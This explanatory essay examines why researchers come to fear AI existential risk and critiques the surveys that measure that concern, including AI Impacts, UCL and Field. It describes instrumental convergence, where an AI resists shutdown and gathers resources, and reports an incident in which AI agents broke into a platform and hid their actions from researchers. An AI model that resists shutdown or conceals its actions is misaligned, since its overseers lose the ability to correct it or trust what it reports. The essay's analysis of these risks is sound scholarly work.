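# Why people come to believe that AI is a serious risk: argument, technical experience, deference and status

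## What needs explaining and which explanations are on offer

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Researchers with much the same training disagree sharply about it. The best-known example is Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI systems. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, notes that LeCun is now the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned.

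Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed to him "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it (NDTV Profit, *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*). Bengio, in an interview with the news agency AFP, named the destruction of humanity as one extreme outcome (The Times of Israel, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware*). His earlier essay *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of catastrophe: destruction by weak actors whom AI has made dangerous, concentration of power among strong actors, and loss of control to AI systems.

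The dispute with LeCun is mostly about loss of control. Speaking in Seoul in October 2026, he rejected the warning. He argued that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity, that engineers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that no all-powerful AI could suddenly appear because progress comes gradually and in many separate fields (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

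Concern about AI risk can take several forms. A person can state a probability, agree with a sentence in a survey, rank the risk above or below other problems, or change jobs because of it, and can do one of these without the others. TRT World's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but disagree on solutions* reports one disagreement, which followed Hinton's decision to leave Google in 2023 and warn about AI in public. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, objected that he was skipping over discrimination and other present harms to worry about something farther off. Her objection was about priorities, and someone could make it while holding almost any view of the probability.

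### The foundational arguments

Two general arguments support the claim that advanced AI would be dangerous by default. One is the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI researchers and engineers, defines alignment as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. In the World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bengio describes it as making AIs behave "according to our instructions". The difference between these descriptions is a large part of the problem, because a system can follow an instruction to the letter and still act against the interests of whoever gave it. Hinton's example, in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), is an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in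 the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one would work out that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world, and so probably did not intend this. But a system can understand what people meant without caring about it, and Hinton thinks that present systems care mainly about achieving whatever goal someone gives them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems, according to NDTV Profit.

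Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different goals would share certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. In the same example, an AI that is switched off removes no carbon dioxide, so a system that plans ahead has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if its designers gave it no wish to survive. Money, computing power and authority over factories would also help it reach its goal. A system with the task of curing a disease or winning a market would have the same reasons to stay on and gain resources. Hinton adds that even a very benevolent system, if it were much smarter than people, would often take control away from them because that is how to get things done. The argument requires that the system pursues its own goals over time and that people cannot simply correct it when it goes wrong, but it does not require malice.

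Sceptics mostly reject those two conditions. Field found that his respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters, which he calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People in the first tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals or drives of their own and that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, so they would reject the first step of the instrumental convergence argument. People in the second expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

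Hinton and LeCun even draw opposite lessons from the same event. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that take actions on their own, broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Ma reports Hinton's view that the agents had instructions to find a way to exploit a software flaw, and went on to collaborate and to hide what they had done from human researchers. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. The two descriptions are fairly similar, since Hinton already worries about systems that single-mindedly do what people asked. They differ over the remedy. LeCun considers such incidents entirely preventable by better engineering, whereas Hinton doubts that people would keep control of something much smarter than themselves.

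### Six explanations and what each would lead one to expect

Perhaps the simplest explanation is that only concerned people know the foundational arguments. Field suggests that scepticism among AI experts may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with its premises. If he is right, researchers who know the arguments should be more concerned than colleagues in similar jobs who do not, and those who encounter the arguments for the first time should become more concerned and stay that way. Sceptics who know the literature well should be rare. LeCun may be one, since he almost certainly knows what Hinton and Bengio think, but a single case shows little about how common such sceptics are.

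Hands-on machine-learning work (training, testing or engineering AI models) could make people either more or less concerned about AI risk. Hinton changed his mind in 2023 after revising his view of how well the systems he had spent his life researching could reason. If working closely with the technology makes people concerned, concern should rise with experience of the most capable models, and people should be able to name something a model did that increased their worry. Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer and professor emeritus at Berkeley, believes nearly the opposite. In Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he complains that many of the worried young people at AI companies are not really engineers, have come from philosophy or the humanities, and have never worked where firms build real products with discipline. If he is right, concern should be concentrated among people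 with little engineering experience and should fade as they gain more.

In discussions of AI risk, "building models" can mean training neural networks or working through the arguments until one has a view that does not rest on anybody's authority. People who write about AI risk on internet forums often mean the second when they urge readers to "build your own model" of the problem. They also call this an "inside view"; a plainer name is own assessment. A philosopher who has never written code may have examined every premise in this way, and an engineer who trains models every day may simply have adopted a colleague's opinion about extinction. Evidence that people who "build models" are more (or less) concerned therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing which activity is meant.

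Another possible explanation is a habit of reasoning abstractly about decisions. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), Bengio says that even a 1% chance of something going really badly wrong is not acceptable to him. Someone who reasons like this can think catastrophe unlikely and still believe the loss would be large enough to justify action. A related habit is being willing to argue about systems that do not exist yet. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whom Field quotes, contrasts an engineering approach, which starts from the problems of existing systems, with a philosophy approach, which considers the limit of very advanced systems and tolerates thought experiments that are implausible today. If these habits matter, we would expect people who assign the same probability to catastrophe to differ in how much priority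 they give the risk. We would also expect people who are concerned about AI to take other improbable disasters unusually seriously, and to change their recommendations little when their estimate drops from 10% to 1%.

Deference means adopting a view because someone trusted holds it, without checking the reasons. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Senator Bernie Sanders argues for action by citing Hinton and the concern of some of the world's leading scientists. A senator has little choice but to defer to specialists, and doing so is often sensible. It is less clear how much specialists themselves defer. If deference were the main cause of belief, people's views would depend more on their friends, teachers and workplaces than on what they know. Many believers would struggle to explain the argument step by step, and when one trusted person changed their mind, the people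 around them would too. Scepticism could spread the same way, for example in a laboratory whose senior members find the subject silly.

Endorsement, a public statement of concern by a person or body of high standing, may change beliefs through deference, or it may only make people who are already concerned more willing to speak. If researchers fear that colleagues will think them cranks, some will keep their concern quiet until a prominent figure makes it respectable. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claims that something like this still happens. *AI教父"辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays his account that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press so as to sound reasonable, and that he has heard the same people voice fear in private. This is one man's report about colleagues he does not name, but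 the explanation can be tested. If endorsement mainly makes people more willing to speak, public statements should multiply after a prominent signature while anonymous survey answers barely change, whereas persuasion should change the anonymous answers too.

Another explanation is self-interest, which may involve money, careers, attention or power. LeCun wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has always hyped the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models (also called open-weight models), which anyone can download and run, and leave him in control. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* also reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic has never advocated such a ban. Jordan suggests that young employees who resign with a warning know that it will attract attention, and that they already have their stock options.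 If interests drive concern, what people say should depend on what they stand to gain, and should change when they change employer.

LeCun accuses people who warn about AI of both delusion and hyping the danger for gain, and the two accusations do not fit together easily, because deluded people believe their own warnings and people who hype a danger for gain need not. He told Forlini that Amodei was "deluded" and that adherents of effective altruism, a philosophical movement much occupied with AI risk, suffer from paranoia in the AI laboratories. Sincere believers would sound at least as worried in private as in public, whereas people exaggerating for gain would sound less worried in private. Coxon's testimony, for what it is worth, favours sincerity. LeCun also told Forlini that the warnings are the worst marketing campaign imaginable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they serve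 the companies' interests, although a company could conceivably lose customers because of them and gain helpful regulation.

### Correlation, selection and the origin of a belief

Most of the evidence on these explanations is correlational. Field, for instance, found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with concepts from the safety literature. Reading that literature may have made the others concerned. But they may have sought it out because they were already worried, or friends who work on AI safety may have passed on both the concepts and the worry. A single survey cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because all three would produce the same correlation. Following the same people over time helps to establish whether the reading or the concern came first. An experiment that randomly assigns people to read the arguments is better still, because readers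 and non-readers will, on average, have had similar friends and similar worries beforehand.

A selection effect is a pattern caused by who joins a group or answers a survey, not by how membership changes them. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied; he acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers are concerned about AI. If 30% of the concerned researchers and 5% of the rest answer a survey, the replies come from 60 concerned researchers and 40 others. The response rate is 10%, and the survey shows 60% concern when the true figure is 20%. With the two response rates reversed, it would show 4%, and no one could detect either error from the replies alone.

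Selection into jobs is an equally serious problem. AI safety researchers are more concerned than other researchers, but hardly anyone would choose that career without some prior concern, so the difference does not show that the work causes the concern. At laboratories that build the most capable systems, concern can instead lead people to leave. Coxon resigned, and Hinton left Google partly to speak more freely. If the most worried people tend to leave, those who remain will look calm, and an observer might wrongly conclude that hands-on work is reassuring.

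Even a complete explanation of why people hold a belief would not settle whether it is true. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Suppose Jordan is entirely right that the young people in Berkeley are naive, like attention and have plenty of stock options. It would still be an open question whether an AI system with a goal has reason to resist being turned off, and the stock options would be irrelevant to the answer. A believer who dismisses LeCun's point about gradual progress because he runs an AI company makes the same mistake.

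How someone came to a belief matters when others treat that belief as evidence. Most people cannot check the technical arguments, so they reasonably ask what informed people think. Suppose that a researcher who works through the arguments is twice as likely to end up concerned if the risk is serious as if it is not. Her concern then doubles the odds that the risk is serious. If ten researchers reached that view independently, each would double the odds, multiplying them by 1,024 in total. If nine of the ten simply trusted the tenth, the odds would only double. If a person would have voiced concern whatever the truth because her salary depended on it, her statement should not change the odds at all. These figures are artificial, and real assessments are never fully independent, since people read the same books and talk to one another.

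The discount applies to sceptics too. If ten engineers dismiss the risk because LeCun does, their agreement adds little evidence beyond his own opinion. Anyone who discounts Amodei's view because he has a stake in the closed models that Anthropic sells has a similar reason to discount LeCun's, since LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta while it was giving away open models.

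## How concern among researchers is measured

The best-known figures on what AI researchers believe about existential risk come from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, it surveyed researchers about the future of their field. In the 2023 survey, the typical respondent gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something comparably bad. A team at University College London asked a different sample of researchers what worried them most about AI, and only about 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, because a researcher could think a catastrophe 5% likely and still worry more about fake news.

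### The AI Impacts surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey. The team wrote to everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI research venues (five conferences and a journal). About 18,500 of the email addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The team offered each respondent $50, because payment had clearly raised the response rate in a pilot. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people who cared about extinction would have no special reason to open it.

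Each respondent received a random selection of the questions, since the whole set would have taken too long. If only 655 people answered a particular question, the other 2,100 may not have been asked it. Because the questions were assigned at random, a large difference between the answers to two versions of a question must come from the wording.

Nearly every respondent received one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed in the cause or the period.

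| Version of the question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| General: future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Century: future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Control: human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The median, the middle of the ordered answers, is 5% and the mean is 16.3%, both close to the real figures for the general version. The 80% answer accounts for almost half of the mean. If it were 40%, the mean would fall to 12.3% and the median would not change. The median therefore describes a typical researcher better, but it doesn't show how many people are well above it. Four of these ten researchers answered at least 10%, as did between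 41% and 51% of those in the real survey, depending on the version.

Losing control of AI systems is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction, since terrorists could also use an obedient system to design a virus. Extinction through loss of control therefore cannot be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Yet the control version of the question produced a higher mean and a higher median (10% rather than 5%). Its mean and median were also higher in 2022. The groups were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the catastrophe easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have read the question as asking how likely extinction would be if people had already lost control.

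Another question asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence, and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. About 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Although 54% rated the alignment problem as very important or among the most important in the field, respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Someone who answers "5%" may therefore not consider herself worried about AI.

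AI Impacts collected the answers to its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports 19,874 invitations, 2,052 replies (10%), and 1,580 respondents after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. On the general version of the extinction question, the mean was 18.3% and the median 10%, compared with 16.2% and 5% a year earlier. Saying that the typical estimate doubled is accurate but makes the change sound larger than it was, because people like round numbers and the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of answers shift. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that figure.

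Respondents gave these answers nearly two years ago, long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. As Portfolio also notes, AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few researchers from the companies that build the most capable models, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. Interviews with their staff do not fill the gap. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of video interviews in which Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Palisade Research, the non-profit behind the series, found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented.

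More recent evidence is weak. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and 30% of them found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. "Very plausible" also cannot be converted into a probability, so the poll does not show whether the AI Impacts figures have risen since 2024.

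### The University College London survey

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues say that asking researchers for probabilities is a mistake. They think the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as though they had special knowledge of the future. They add that its forecasting questions reveal little about how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are, and leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

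They drew their own sample from people who had posted AI papers on arXiv, an online archive of research papers, between January 2020 and February 2024. In June 2024 they invited 99,516 of these people, chosen at random, and offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260, or 4.3% of those invited. About three quarters of these respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

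Respondents picked benefits and harms from lists, agreed or disagreed with statements, and answered an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk, which is the source of the "3%" in the paper's abstract.

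The 3.4% figure depends partly on how the team divided the categories. "Alignment and control" (4.0% of answers) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) are separate categories, although AI Impacts asks about extinction and severe disempowerment together. The three categories add up to 8.4%, but the true total is probably lower, because some answers may belong to more than one category and some worries about alignment have nothing to do with catastrophe. One respondent, for example, worried about relying on AI for important decisions without knowing whether it serves our interests. A broader definition could perhaps double the 3.4%, but the share would still be small.

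The words "one thing" matter more, because someone who thinks extinction 10% likely and a flood of misinformation certain would probably write "misinformation". The AI Impacts surveys produce a similar ranking when the questions are about concern instead of probability. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. In the December 2024 round the figure was 83%, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The two research teams' findings about respondents' priorities therefore largely agree.

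O'Donovan and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that researchers tend to view AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. Their data do not really support this, because they did not ask respondents how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The survey did not define AGI, which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.

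Rankings also change with the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose their three greatest concerns from a list of 24 risks and to rate the severity of the risks in their own field. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity. Part of the difference may come from who was judging, since only experts in the relevant field rated a risk's severity, while all the experts could choose it as a concern. It is also natural to be more concerned about a familiar risk than about a more severe one.

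### How much the answer depends on the question

The largest known effect of question format comes from an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023). College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. The lower estimates came from people who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X".

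A box for a percentage suggests a whole number between 0 and 100, so 1% seems tiny even though it would be an enormous risk by everyday standards. Writing "1 in X" makes it as easy to enter a million as a hundred. But the lightning example also influences people, because it implies that a sensible answer is somewhere near 1 in 300,000. The experiment suggests that many people have no settled number in mind and form one from cues in the question. It does not show that they really believe the smaller number.

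Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, responds to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that a researcher who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and would be unlikely to write 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and she argues it would be odd if all of them had meant a minuscule number. She adds that nobody has replicated the effect as far as she knows, and that researchers who have thought more about the subject do not give lower numbers.

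Her argument works well against the idea that people round tiny probabilities up, but less well against the idea that they had no probability in mind until someone asked for one. AI researchers are used to numbers, which may protect them somewhat, but their forecasts also change with how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, respondents asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away. Others were asked for the probability by particular years, and their answers implied 34 years. The combined forecast for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the forecast for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. A change of format can double researchers' forecasts about their own field, so a figure such as 5% for extinction is a rough indication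 at best.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects to the assumptions in the survey's questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he declined a 2023 invitation to take part after reading the questions. He says many of them come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and some require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

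This assumption does not seem to have inflated the numbers. The question that includes it, about good and bad outcomes, produced a mean of 9% for extremely bad outcomes, well below the 14% to 19% on the three extinction questions, which do not include it. Perhaps dividing 100% among several outcomes reminded people that things might go well. Dietterich would still be right to object if someone quoted the 9% as a plain forecast, because researchers gave that figure on the assumption that such machines will arrive.

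Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complains that the survey asks about extinction without specifying how it would happen. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to explain why researchers are concerned. One respondent may answer 10% because she expects AI systems to resist being switched off, and another because he expects criminals to design viruses with AI. The answers look identical, but only the first depends on the foundational arguments. Grace acknowledges that it is also unclear how much of the probability refers to literal extinction rather than to other disastrous outcomes, and she sees some evidence that the fraction is low.

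Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, and nobody asks them to justify their figures. Grace accepts that the forecasts are rough, but replies that governments bet on guesses about the future whatever they do. She adds that people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which she says would have been a good reason for the public to relax if it had been true. The surveys refute that claim even if the estimates are inaccurate, provided that the respondents gave them sincerely.

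### Who answers

Dietterich's refusal shows how a survey can lose sceptics, but AI Impacts has good evidence that few others left for the same reason after reading the questions. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentions human extinction. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end. The median also stays at 5% if we exclude respondents who had thought more than a little about the subject, who are the most likely to have taken part because they were worried.

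These results give little information about the large majority who never opened the survey. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts let people explain why they declined, but only twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation because she does not usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people who get less email, and she objects that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

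Selection could well have exaggerated how common high estimates of extinction risk are, but it is very unlikely to have produced them from almost nothing. In 2023, 41% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% on the direct extinction question where that share was lowest. If researchers with such views were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 26%. For the true share to be only 5%, they would have to be about thirteen times as likely to respond, which seems implausible given that the invitation did not mention risk and the payment was the same for everybody.

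Selection can be much stronger when people know the topic in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard University event on AI existential risk, using an adapted version of the general question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. People who attend such an event are hardly typical, but the event also took place more than two years after the 2023 survey, and respondents chose from ranges instead of writing a number.

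The UCL survey is more exposed to non-response bias, because fewer people answered and nobody was paid. Grace makes this criticism in her FAQ and adds that the UCL team does not seem to have reported any effort to reduce or measure the bias. She runs a competing survey, so she is not neutral, but the response rates support her. The 2026 paper explains in detail how the team found the authors it surveyed, so her other complaint, that the UCL sample is not transparent, does not apply to it. O'Donovan and colleagues themselves assume some self-selection. Its direction is hard to guess, since a survey about responsibility and public attitudes might attract people who care about present harms as easily as people who fear extinction.

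### Comparisons that can still be made

Comparing two groups is safest when both answered the same question in the same survey. If a percentage box raises people's estimates, it raises them in both groups, so a difference between the groups can still be informative. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, for example, respondents whose first degree was from Asia gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment than others. Comparisons by sector, or by how much respondents had already thought about the subject, have the same advantage. In the UCL survey, 5% of the researchers who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

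Non-response can still distort a comparison between men and women, but only if the link between people's views and whether they respond differs between the two groups. Women were about two thirds as likely as the average researcher to answer the 2023 survey, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. The low response rate does not by itself make this difference false, but it would be false if, for example, the most worried women had stayed away while the most worried men had taken part. Nobody has evidence that this happened, but the surveys cannot rule it out.

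Comparisons over time are reasonably reliable when the wording stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the median on the general extinction question stayed at 5% and the mean rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%, while the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence came forward by thirteen years. AI Impacts had also expanded its survey from two venues to six, but respondents from the original two gave much the same answers as the full sample. Researchers therefore seem to have come to expect powerful AI much sooner without becoming more worried about extinction, which is surprising if having less time to prepare increases the danger. The increase between 2023 and 2024 is less certain because the response rate fell from 15% to 10%.

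The UCL team copied some of its wording from British opinion polls, so researchers can also be compared with the public on some questions. Of the researchers, 9% thought that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. The researchers came from 92 countries, but those in Britain did not differ substantially from the rest. The gap is wide enough that differences in who responded probably do not explain all of it.

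The 5% from AI Impacts and the 3% from UCL cannot be subtracted or averaged, since one is a probability and the other is a share of people. Even two probabilities can be impossible to compare. If college graduates answered in the "1 in X" format and researchers answered in percentages, the researchers could appear a thousand times more concerned even if both groups were equally concerned.

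## Researchers who know the arguments and researchers who do not

Researchers who know the foundational arguments tend to be somewhat more concerned about AI than researchers who do not. Three studies found this using different measures of what people know. The difference is fairly small, though, and none shows that learning the arguments caused it. Field's survey of 111 AI researchers and engineers addresses the question most directly, but about seven AI safety specialists may account for half or more of the pattern in his data.

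### What counts as knowing the arguments

Field asked respondents how well they knew four terms from the safety literature and four from machine learning. The possible answers, which he scored from 0 to 4, were "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well". The safety terms were the alignment problem, instrumental convergence, scalable oversight (methods of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people) and coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed). The "know a little" column below is the remainder after subtracting the two shares that Field reports.

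| Safety term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

Field's abstract wrongly says that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. That is the share who chose one of the top two answers. Another 16% knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The true share is probably higher, because the remaining 63% also covers people who had heard of the term but knew nothing more. The error matters because Field attributes scepticism to many experts never having come across the argument, and his data show this for fewer people than the abstract suggests.

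People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Among the same respondents, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the textbook name for choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data. Most people who train neural networks do roughly this. Something similar may be true of instrumental convergence. About 51% of respondents agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% expected these drives but hardly knew the technical name for the reasoning behind them. Field also relied on respondents' own ratings of how well they knew each term, and did not test their knowledge.

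An older set of interviews partly avoids this difficulty, because the interviewer, Vael Gates, explained the arguments. Gates spoke to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that the conversations lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

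To introduce the alignment problem, Gates described an AI chief executive told to maximise profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Designers find it hard to turn wishes like these into something a machine can optimise. Gates then asked what the researcher thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates also asked about instrumental convergence, specifically whether such systems would have an incentive to make sure nobody could shut them off.

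Of the researchers Gates asked, about 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. In Field's later survey, two thirds of respondents knew at least a little about the alignment problem, a more demanding standard than having heard of it. The vocabulary has probably spread, although Field's respondents may also have been unusually interested in safety.

AI Impacts used a much broader measure in 2023, when it asked all its respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Someone who had spent years thinking about the unemployment such machines might cause could truthfully answer "a great deal" without having heard of either foundational argument.

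### How large the difference is

Field found a correlation of −0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Respondents who were more familiar with the concept tended to agree less, but differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in agreement (the square of −0.23 is about 0.05). If all 111 people answered both questions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.40, given sampling error alone. Field also had twenty pairs of this kind to examine, from four safety terms and five key beliefs, and reports that some were statistically significant. We would expect about one to look significant by chance even if knowledge and belief were unrelated.

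The difference looks larger in percentages. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. But scalable oversight is research on supervising powerful systems, and people who study it presumably think that supervision is difficult. Instrumental convergence is the argument that bears most directly on switching machines off, but the comparison Field reports for it concerns a different belief. Of those who knew the term, 29% thought that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, compared with 41% of those who knew it less well. Only about two dozen respondents were in the group that knew the term, so the twelve-point gap could easily be due to chance.

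It is hard to know how the low response rate affected these results. Field's consent form told people that he would assess their familiarity with AI safety and ask them to read about an AI threat, so those with no interest in the subject could leave at once. This could have made the link between knowledge and concern look weaker or stronger than it is. If people tended to reply when they either knew the subject or worried about it, the respondents who knew little would include an unusually large share of worriers, and the survey would understate how strongly knowledge and concern go together among researchers in general. If the people who stayed were mainly informed enthusiasts for safety and uninformed critics who wanted to object, the survey would overstate the link.

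The AI Impacts survey has far more respondents. Grace and colleagues compared people who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines with people who had thought about them a lot or a great deal. The outcomes come from the question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. The 2024 version of the paper gives these figures:

| Share giving more than 10% to | Little or very little thought (621 people) | A lot or a great deal of thought (1,113 people) |
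|---|---|---|
| An extremely good outcome | 68% | 41% |
| An extremely bad outcome | 34% | 71% |

These numbers, which imply that thinking about the subject goes with far greater pessimism, cannot be right because they contradict other results in the same paper. Among those who had thought more, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. At least half of them therefore answered 5% or less, so 71% cannot have answered more than 10%. Their median for an extremely good outcome was 15%, so at least half answered 15% or more, which contradicts the finding that only 41% answered more than 10%.

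The most likely explanation is that the 41% and the 71% were swapped. In that case, 34% of those who had thought little and 41% of those who had thought a lot would have given extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. Combined, the two groups would come to about 38%, which matches the share the paper reports for all respondents. For extremely good outcomes, the shares would be 68% and 71%. The paper seems to treat "more than 10%" and "at least 10%" as the same thing, which would explain the small discrepancies that remain. The seven-point gap on extremely bad outcomes is unlikely to be due to chance in groups of this size, but it is a much weaker result than the printed table suggests.

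Answers to the separate question about extinction or severe disempowerment support this interpretation. People who had thought a lot gave a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% among people who had thought little. Those who had thought more also gave a higher median probability to extremely good outcomes, 15% compared with 10%. People who have thought more seem to expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad.

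In Gates's interviews, the difference is even smaller relative to the uncertainty. Of the 95 interviewees who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 objected to it at some point, so at least 18 did both. Gates and Maheen Shermohammed, who analysed the interviews together, counted all 55 as accepting the argument, which makes agreement look more common than it would if they had counted everyone who did both as undecided.

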